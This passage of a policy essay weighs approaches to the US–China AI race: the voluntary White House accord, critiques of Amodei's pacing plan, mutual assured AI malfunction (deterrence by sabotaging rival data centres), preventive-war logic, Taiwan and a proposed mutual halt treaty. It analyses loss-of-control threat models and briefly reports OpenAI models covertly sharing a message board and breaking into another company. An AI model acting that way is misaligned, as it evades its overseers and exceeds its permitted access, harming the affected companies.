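On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, Trump and leaders of Nvidia and the five main American laboratories signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed that companies should have four layers of control over frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and afterwards
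- a separate internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no new regulations and has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

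Outside evaluation resembles Amodei's first step, so Trump accepted part of the plan soon after denouncing it. But none of the Accord's four layers limits how fast a company can develop its models.

### Would slowing down give China the lead?

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that America could win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and that a slowdown would damage both chances. Chinese companies already lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Amodei wants someone to stay responsible for a model and be able to withdraw it, which is impossible once people have their own copies. This is a strong objection to some of his safety rules, but it has little to do with speed, because an American laboratory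 could publish open models or keep them closed at either pace.

On superintelligence, Parrack replies that America's more important advantage is its compute, about nine times China's. Even if the best Chinese and American models were equally good, the United States could run roughly nine times as many copies. A slower pace might also avoid mistakes that waste time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

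Nine times as many AI workers would greatly help an economy, but they would be less reassuring if China had a slightly better model that could find security flaws the American ones missed. Parrack's argument also depends on chip controls continuing to work, and no one can be sure that a slower pace would have prevented OpenAI's setbacks. The case for pacing would be stronger if China slowed down too. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), Hal Brands says Washington must make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

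### Does the China limit make the proposal empty?

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if that failed and Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing, which is close to what Amodei proposes from the start.

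The dispute is mostly about how hard the safety problem is. If eight well-spent months could fix the worst flaws in today's models, the lead is worth spending even without an agreement. If the problem takes ten years to solve, doing so only delays the danger slightly. Nobody has shown which is true, but Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence favours the longer estimate.

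Vitalik Buterin (2026) makes a related objection in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He says Alexander's Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly racing for dominance, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys hurry to build dangerous AI before anyone else. The two plans differ if the leader really stops to work on safety, but until then outsiders can't tell them apart, and Beijing has no reason to assume that an American company will stop when it says it will.

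This is less true of Amodei's current proposal, which would slow companies down now. He also says his "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices push competitors to improve, does not mean rushing to build safe AI first. But he concedes being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is a bad tradeoff because even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

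### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but does not trust the industry to regulate itself. He notes that Amodei wants the government to require practices Anthropic already follows, and that Amodei's worries did not stop him from taking Anthropic public. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

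Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Supervisors can work inside banks because the law puts them there and the banks fear heavy fines. An evaluator whom Anthropic invites in has no such power. Karpf has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earned a fifth of what employees did, many would eventually apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's backers paid the evaluators as much as employees, they would hardly be independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

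Part 2, which came out ten weeks later, answers some of this. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators. He would let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and he opposes shielding companies from lawsuits just because they comply with federal law. These requests suggest that he wants more than comfortable regulation. But requiring access would not settle who pays the evaluators or prevent them from taking jobs at the companies they inspect. Congress could address both problems by funding the evaluators through an industry-wide levy and making them wait a few years before joining a company they had inspected.

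## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage, and the danger of war

A country that is behind in AI does not need to catch up if it can stop the leader from getting further ahead. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal that states keep the peace by threatening to sabotage one another's bids for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published it in a March 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt has invested in AI and military drones, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. The proposal does not obviously serve those interests, because under it the US government would leave American data centres open to attack.

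### The proposal

The argument starts from two ways an American superintelligence could ruin China. If its developers kept control of it, the United States might use it to build weapons and break into networks faster than China could respond. If they lost control, the AI would endanger people in Shanghai as much as people in San Francisco. Beijing would therefore have a reason to stop the project without knowing which outcome to expect. The same reasoning applies to Moscow, and to Washington if China is ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that even America's allies would have grounds for alarm, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

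The first danger arises only if superintelligence would bring dominance, which many analysts doubt. A government that dismissed the prospect of decisive new weapons might still want to stop a reckless laboratory abroad, because the second danger does not depend on dominance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to respond in steps. States would first spy on the rival to learn what it is building, then covertly spoil or slow the work in ways that might pass for ordinary faults. Next they would launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally they would physically attack the data centres. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to stop before anyone dies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) places the destruction of chip supply chains among the most severe steps.

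The three authors think governments would drift into something like this anyway. Much of their advice is about making it less dangerous:

- Governments should tell one another which projects would provoke them, and how they would respond.
- They should put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.
- They should avoid fortifying data centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid.
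- They should let rivals see enough to know that no secret bid is under way, and eventually accept inspections.

The strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and hostile regimes. It covers a case that MAIM does not, since a terrorist group with a stolen model has no data centre to threaten. Competitiveness means staying strong in chips, drones and the wider economy, partly by making more chips in the United States.

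These parts also conflict with one another. Securing American models against terrorists makes them harder for Chinese spies to watch, and MAIM depends on that spying. If the United States builds up its own chip industry while denying chips to China, it will also look to Beijing rather like a country preparing the bid that MAIM is meant to prevent.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. The two arrangements are less alike than their names suggest.

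| Question | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What does each side threaten? | To destroy the attacker's cities | To disable the rival's AI project |
| When would it act? | After the rival attacks | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| How visible is the trigger? | Satellites and radar detect missile launches within minutes | The trigger is research inside a company's computers, which outsiders can barely see |
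| Does it matter who did it? | Yes, because the reply must hit the attacker | Less, because anonymous sabotage still stops the work |
| Can the target recover? | Not in any useful time | Often within months or years, by repairing or rebuilding |

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence holds because it involves so little uncertainty. Each side would see the missiles coming, know who had fired them, and still have enough weapons left to retaliate. By contrast, a state that sabotaged an AI project could not even be confident that it had stopped the work.

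Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that it does not rely on retaliation, so it does not need a force that survives a first strike. It also does not require identifying the saboteur, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back regardless of who would carry it out. They consider the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme a closer precedent than the Cold War. Their reply answers the objections about retaliation and attribution, but it makes the whole scheme depend on sabotage working.

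Michael Mazarr of RAND raises a more fundamental objection, that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). Peace held then because neither superpower could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side has to stay ready to strike first and persuade the other that it will.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project a rival destroys, so it has little to lose by going ahead despite the threat of sabotage.

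Let V be what a government would gain from superintelligence, p the chance that sabotage stops it, and C any further harm the sabotage does to the government. If the government gives up the project, it gains and loses nothing. If it tries, it gains V with probability 1 − p and loses C with probability p, so the threat deters it only if pC is greater than (1 − p)V. If C is zero, trying is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of success. If V is 100, sabotage has to work more than 80% of the time to deter the government when C is 25, and more than half the time when C is 100.

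Sabotage could do great harm in practice, because the same data centres might also run a country's banks and hospitals, and an attack might lead to war. The proposal therefore involves a trade-off, since putting AI data centres in remote places makes an attack less harmful but also makes the threat of one a weaker deterrent.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even if a determined rival went ahead. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know what it intended, and could then consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps", which presumably include force. So MAIM could slow a rival and reveal its intentions, but if the rival still refused to stop, other states would face the choice between submission and war that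 MAIM was supposed to spare them.

### Where is the line, and who can see it?

For MAIM to work, governments must know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the trigger be fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems develop the next generation without human involvement. This is the most extreme form of recursive self-improvement, and they distinguish it from today's research, in which AI assists people.

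Wildeford and Delaney doubt that anyone could identify the moment when one becomes the other. A country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Events in 2026 support this view. AI took over more and more of the work in American laboratories, but people still direct the research. A Chinese official who wanted to enforce the red line would have struggled to say when anyone crossed it.

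David Abecassis has the opposite worry, that autonomous research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. They also argue that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but they have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tried to test the threshold. The point is fair for deterrence in general, but the comparison makes MAIM look stronger than it is, because hardly anyone outside a company can tell how much of its research is automated, whereas a power grid failure is obvious.

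In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold argues that the central weakness of deterrence is the difficulty of observing a rival's progress. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre and help estimate how much power it uses, but they cannot show whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model, much less how capable that model is. Even developers can miss what their own models are doing, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than they do. OpenAI, for example, noticed that its models had been sharing a message board only after the models had broken into another company.

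Wildeford and Delaney suggest that developers might also hide their work by burying data centres or spreading training across many smaller sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to hide easily, and that security at most laboratories is so lax that capable states can find out what they need. Both claims were reasonable in September 2025, but they could stop being true, because laboratories can improve their security and better algorithms can do the same work with fewer chips. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the paper suggests that states might agree to keep their computing centralised so that each stayed vulnerable, but such an agreement would require much of the trust that MAIM was designed to do without.

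Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that most of these problems come from the race itself. Beijing would worry about a secret American project even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This is their best reply, and it means that critics cannot assume the race would be calm without MAIM. But a declared policy of sabotage would still add to the danger by giving every developer a new reason to hide its work.

### Escalation, and the case for protection

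The victim of an attack may not see it as limited, even if the attacker does. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American superintelligence than a nuclear war. Rehman and colleagues fear instead that each side would watch the other with near paranoia and that a false alarm could start a war, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

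The stability of deterrence depends heavily on whether milder forms of sabotage remain possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage infeasible. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos make this outcome more plausible because they help defenders find and repair flaws in their software. If such models help defenders more than attackers, states will lose the milder options as the stakes rise.

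The severe forms might not work either. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that an attacker does not have to hit everything, since most of the industry depends on a few enormous sites and a fragile supply chain. They are probably right that such an attack could delay a project, but the argument that it could end one is much less convincing, because a government that had just been attacked would have strong reason to rebuild in safer places.

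In the past year, several American groups have argued for making data centres harder to attack. ARI (2026) recommends that the government designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure and protect it as a whole. Frelinger and Mueller want enough resilience that an attack would not be worthwhile. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI industries. Each would also watch the other closely, avoid falling far behind, and spread out and harden its data centres.

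Protecting data centres has a clear advantage over deliberately leaving them vulnerable to reassure China, because vulnerable data centres are also exposed to other attackers. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that neither side faces a single moment of defeat. If he is wrong, protection could backfire. If the United States raced towards superintelligence and protected its projects from sabotage, China would be left to choose between doing nothing and using its heaviest weapons. This is the strongest reason to take MAIM seriously, since it is at least meant to give a frightened government an option short of war.

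In the CNAS report of August 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, urges Washington to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from building AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China succeeds. He wants officials to consider options that include military strikes on Chinese data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to a French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said it would be the height of recklessness to bomb data centres for what they might do in future.

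Stokes holds no office, and he proposes an exercise, not an attack. But if Washington think tanks are discussing such an attack, Americans should assume that someone in Beijing is studying how to carry one out against them.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the Perry World House collection that threatening force against a state that breaks agreed safety standards is different from attacking because no standards exist and a rival seems to be getting ahead. In the first case, the target knows the rule and can avoid the attack by following it. MAIM would be considerably safer as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will develop that way.

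### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

MAIM assumes that a government would rather attack than let a rival become overwhelmingly powerful. The best-known explanation of why it might comes from James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, he asks why governments fight when war is so destructive that some peaceful deal should always leave both sides better off. One of his answers, which he calls a commitment problem, is that a state about to become much stronger cannot bind itself to keep the deal later.

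Suppose the United States and China are dividing benefits worth 100, of which 20 arrive this year and 80 in later years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking everything, and each loses 10 to the war whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each side. A peaceful split that gave China 45 and the United States 55 would be better for both.

Now suppose that the United States will have superintelligence next year, and that China's chance of winning a war will then fall to 10%. Fighting over the remaining 80 would be worth 8 − 10 = −2 to China. China would rather accept nothing than fight, so the United States would no longer have to offer it anything. Before the change, the United States can hand over at most this year's 20. China expects 40 from fighting now, so it attacks. Both countries end up worse off than under the 45–55 split, which China had no reason to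 believe the United States would honor.

China would not attack if the shift in power were smaller. If its chance of winning fell only to 40%, a later war would be worth 32 − 10 = 22 to China, so the United States would have to leave it at least that much. Adding this year's 20 makes 42, which is slightly better than fighting now. China would also wait if war did 50 of damage to each side instead of 10, because fighting now would then be worth nothing to it.

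A preventive attack makes sense only if the attacker expects to lose a great deal of power otherwise and can withstand the consequences of fighting. Sabotage is less dangerous for the attacker than war, so a government that would never start a nuclear war to stop a rival might still damage a training run.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. No court or alliance could enforce such a promise against a country that had become stronger than all others combined. The United States could make the promise more believable by giving up some power in advance, for example by sharing control of the system, but few governments do that while they are winning.

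Fearon himself doubts that AI will create such a large shift between nuclear powers. In his chapter for Perry World House, he argues that AGI probably could not disarm a country that hides and disperses its nuclear weapons well. Coming second would then be unpleasant but survivable, and would not justify an attack. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also concludes that the military gains from having AGI first are smaller than people expect, and that policymakers who accept this will feel less pressure to race.

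But leaders act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller of RAND warns that fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if no AI could carry one out. American officials and executives should therefore be careful about describing superintelligence as a prize that gives its owner everything. They may be trying to win support at home for faster development, but Chinese leaders can hear the claim too, and it gives them a reason to attack whether or not it is true.

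### What governments have done before

In the closest parallel to the present rivalry, the United States decided not to attack. In 1963 the Kennedy administration knew that China was working on an atomic bomb. Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev was not interested. American officials also studied air strikes and covert sabotage. In 1964 a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers rejected an unprovoked attack that September, and China tested its bomb a month later. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed these discussions from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

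The United States was far stronger than China, which had no nuclear weapons yet, but it still chose to accept China becoming a nuclear power. American intelligence had also expected a plutonium bomb, and China exploded a uranium one. An air strike planned on that intelligence might have missed an important part of the nuclear programme. A spy today would find an AI project harder to understand than a reactor.

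In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Iraq never used the reactor, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. Inspectors dismantled that programme only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War. An attack on an AI laboratory could likewise turn a commercial project that outsiders can partly see into a secret military one.

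Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the best example of covert sabotage. It damaged about 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months, and security researchers discovered the worm after it had spread well beyond the plant. No war followed, which supports Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's claim that states can sabotage important projects without starting one, although Stuxnet delayed Iran only briefly. A short delay could matter more in AI, where the American lead is only months.

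The longer record with Iran is less reassuring. Hendrycks and Khoja cite Iran's case as a model of how a state can hold back a dangerous programme. The United States and Israel moved from sabotage to bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and by the following March Iran was bombing data centres in neighbouring countries. The earlier attacks may not have caused the later ones, but the conflict did escalate beyond sabotage.

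*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists other cases, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The Allies were already at war with Germany, so the sabotage did not risk starting a war. North Korea built a nuclear bomb despite the American sabotage.

In all of these attacks, the target had no nuclear weapons or the attacker kept its methods covert. Governments have been much more careful with nuclear powers that could hit back. In 1969, when China already had the bomb, the Soviet Union considered striking its nuclear sites but held back. This history gives good reason to expect spying and covert sabotage between the United States and China, and much less reason to expect missile strikes. A believable threat to a country's survival might change that, although the officials of 1964 were also worried about a technology that could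 destroy cities.

### Would a closing window lead China to Taiwan?

A government that is afraid to attack its rival's homeland might attack a target closer to its own. American AI labs need a steady supply of advanced chips from TSMC in Taiwan, while export controls already keep most of the best chips from Chinese companies. A war or blockade that stopped production would therefore hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, at least at first.

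Beijing also claims Taiwan for reasons that have nothing to do with chips. If Chinese leaders thought American superintelligence would soon make taking Taiwan permanently impossible, they might see a last chance to seize it and slow American AI development at the same time. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that treating AI as a contest with one winner makes conflict more likely, potentially including a conflict over Taiwan.

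Attacking Taiwan to win the AI race makes sense only if superintelligence is neither very close nor very far away. Even if an attack stopped new chip deliveries, the United States would still have the chips already in its data centres. If superintelligence were a year away, those chips might be enough to finish it, and a war would give Americans a strong reason to hurry. If it were 15 years away, they would have time to build chip factories outside Taiwan, and TSMC already makes chips in Arizona. Beijing would have to be confident that the timing fell between these extremes before starting a war.

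China would not gain much AI capability from the factories either. They depend on Dutch machines, Japanese materials and constant foreign maintenance, and an invasion would cut off all three. Chinese companies use foreign-made chips that they have bought, rented or smuggled, so a long halt in production would hurt them too.

Invading Taiwan would carry large military risks for China with or without AI. An invading force would have to cross about 130 kilometres of sea at the strait's narrowest point. Fearon expects AGI to favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves when they move and AGI would make weapons more accurate. But he allows that better targeting could help China knock out American forces in the western Pacific in the opening stage of an attack. American bases there are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. The prospect of better targeting would give Beijing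 a reason to wait for better AI of its own rather than attack soon for fear of losing its chance.

Chinese leaders would also have to believe that they were running out of time to act. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Leaders who see it that way have little reason to risk an invasion. They might see it differently if the American lead grew from some months to two years, as Anthropic hopes, and if American officials kept saying that whoever was ahead would win everything.

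Making more chips in the United States, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend, would reduce what Beijing could achieve by attacking Taiwan. But it would also give Washington less reason to defend the island, and Chinese leaders who want Taiwan for its own sake might be more encouraged by that than by any possible gain in AI.

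## The case for a mutual halt

Nobody would need to threaten sabotage if no country tried to build superintelligence. Supporters of a mutual halt believe nobody would win this race, because whoever finishes first is likely to provoke a war, lose control of the system, or give a handful of people power that nobody can check. They want the United States, China and everyone else to stop before building superintelligence, and to resume only when scientists know how to build it safely.

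### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing in *The Manhattan Trap*, published a month after the congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme. They grant two assumptions that the case for such a programme needs. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and act above all to survive. Coming second would be tolerable if superintelligence brought no such advantage, and the United States would have no one to race against if Chinese leaders did not understand the stakes.

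From these assumptions they derive three dangers, which a country would have to survive one after another in order to win.

If American superintelligence could disarm China, Beijing has a reason to attack before the project is finished. China might not attack if it did not grasp the danger, but that contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. Better security would protect the American lead by stopping Chinese spies from stealing the work, but it would also give Beijing more reason to use force.

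A system that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman also think a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. But a sudden leap would leave researchers the least time to check that their safety methods still worked.

If the United States built superintelligence first, whoever controlled it would have the same advantage over other Americans as the country had over China. A race increases this danger because it rewards speed and secrecy, which leave little room for oversight by Congress or the courts.

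The argument applies only to people who accept both assumptions. Aschenbrenner accepts both, so it is a serious problem for him. It matters much less to an official who wants American companies to sell more chips and software than Chinese ones, and Katzke and Futerman do not object to that kind of competition. They also decline to estimate how likely loss of control is, although much of the case for a halt depends on that probability.

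### Two games

Many people who consider the race inevitable think of it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer neither racing to both racing.

Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a government, a mutual halt is worth 60, and losing is worth 0. If only one country races, it wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff.

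| Winner certain to keep control | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 60, 60 | 0, 100 |
| **US races** | 100, 0 | 50, 50 |

If China halts, the United States gets a payoff of 100 by racing and 60 by halting. If China races, the United States gets 50 by racing and nothing by halting. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 50, although each would get 60 if both halted.

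Now suppose both governments believe that the winner has a 30% chance of losing control of the system, and that this would have a payoff of −100 for each of them, no matter who built it. Racing alone is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40.

| 30% chance that the winner loses control | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 60, 60 | −30, 40 |
| **US races** | 40, −30 | 5, 5 |

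This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. If China halts, the United States now prefers to halt as well, because a payoff of 60 is better than 40. With these payoffs, the game changes once the chance of losing control passes 20%.

However, fear of losing control is not enough to end the race. If China races, the United States does better by racing too, because halting alone would leave it exposed to a Chinese accident and give up any chance of winning. Each side therefore needs some confidence that the other will halt. In the second table, the United States should halt only if it thinks China is at least 64% likely to halt. If the risk of losing control were 50%, a 29% chance of China halting would be enough.

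The payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's example favor a halt more strongly. A mutual halt is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and halting alone 0. A state should then halt if it sees even an 11% chance that its rival will. They therefore say that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. They are right that a trust dilemma doesn't require perfect inspections, but how good the inspections must be depends heavily on payoffs that nobody can measure.

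Some of the people leading the race say they would stop if others did. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing, and Amodei said something similar in February. These statements are encouraging, but they do not show whether the speakers would still hold back after their rivals had stopped. Each side in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race, and would say so, but it would gain more by continuing to race after the other side stopped.

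### Which beliefs decide it

The chance of losing control matters most, but the payoffs matter too. An American who thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control would value a Chinese victory at −100 instead of 0. If the risk of losing control is 30%, that person would still prefer a mutual halt, but would have to be 78% sure that China would also halt, instead of 64%. Someone who expects the loser of the race to remain safe and fairly prosperous has less to fear from trusting China.

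Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work this out more generally. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and measure the cost of that catastrophe against the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

- If losing control would cost less than about 1.6 times what a safe win is worth, both sides race.
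- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma.
- Above 8.9 times, each side pauses whatever the other does.

If the winner's advantage is only 70% as large, the trust dilemma begins at about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Persuading governments that superintelligence would not bring total dominance could therefore help achieve a halt as much as persuading them that it is dangerous.

In the model, the country that is behind is also harder to persuade to pause. If the leader had a 90% chance of winning when both sides took the same approach, it would pause as long as its rival did, even if it saw no harm to itself in a catastrophe. The follower would pause only if it considered catastrophe at least 3.7 times as bad as winning would be good. China is therefore more tempted to cheat than the United States in this model, although Americans tend to ask whether their own country can risk stopping.

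These results make a halt look somewhat easier than it is, because in the model a state that pauses can still win later, which fits careful development better than a ban lasting decades. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control, but their main examples are from 2023 and 2024, including the Biden order that Trump later revoked.

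### A draft treaty

Campaigners have been drafting treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed draft so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for longer than most. It would limit the number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a model.

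| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Ban |
| Training with 10²² operations or more, up to those limits | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | The owner must keep it in a monitored facility |

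Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rules would affect almost no hobbyists. Someone breaking the rules with a cluster that size would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

Limits on computation would not work for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a permitted training run in four years could match one that takes 81 times as much computation today. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, and lets the two governments interview researchers and track where they work.

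This surveillance is the most intrusive part of the plan, and a government could easily abuse it. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a much greater threat to freedom. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is 50 years away, people would be under surveillance long before they saw any benefit, and they may never see one.

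The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each had a veto. Owners would have 120 days to move their chip clusters into monitored sites. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving safety problems and broadly agreed that their methods worked. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is ready to sign, so they also suggest starting with smaller steps, such as setting up hotlines and declaring where large data centres are.

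Advocates of a mutual halt reject racing ahead and pausing at the last moment, which Scott Alexander favours, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to police everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another.

MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue for a treaty in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that they defend their claims about the danger at length, but say far less about why a treaty is the best answer or why governments must sign it now.

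### The public statement and the Sanders-Casar bill

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, also signed.

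People with such different politics could sign the statement because it leaves out thresholds, enforcement and China. Mowshowitz wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that any reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development for the following few years.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would immediately affect the competition between the United States and rival states. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Sanders's office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill would also direct the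 government to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

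### What would a halt cost?

A superintelligence that people controlled might cure diseases that kill millions every year, so people could die because of a delay. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up valuable abilities. It would let people keep using existing models and would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars and medical tools. These exemptions help less than they seem to, because the agreement would still forbid more capable general models, which might help chemists as much as programmers.

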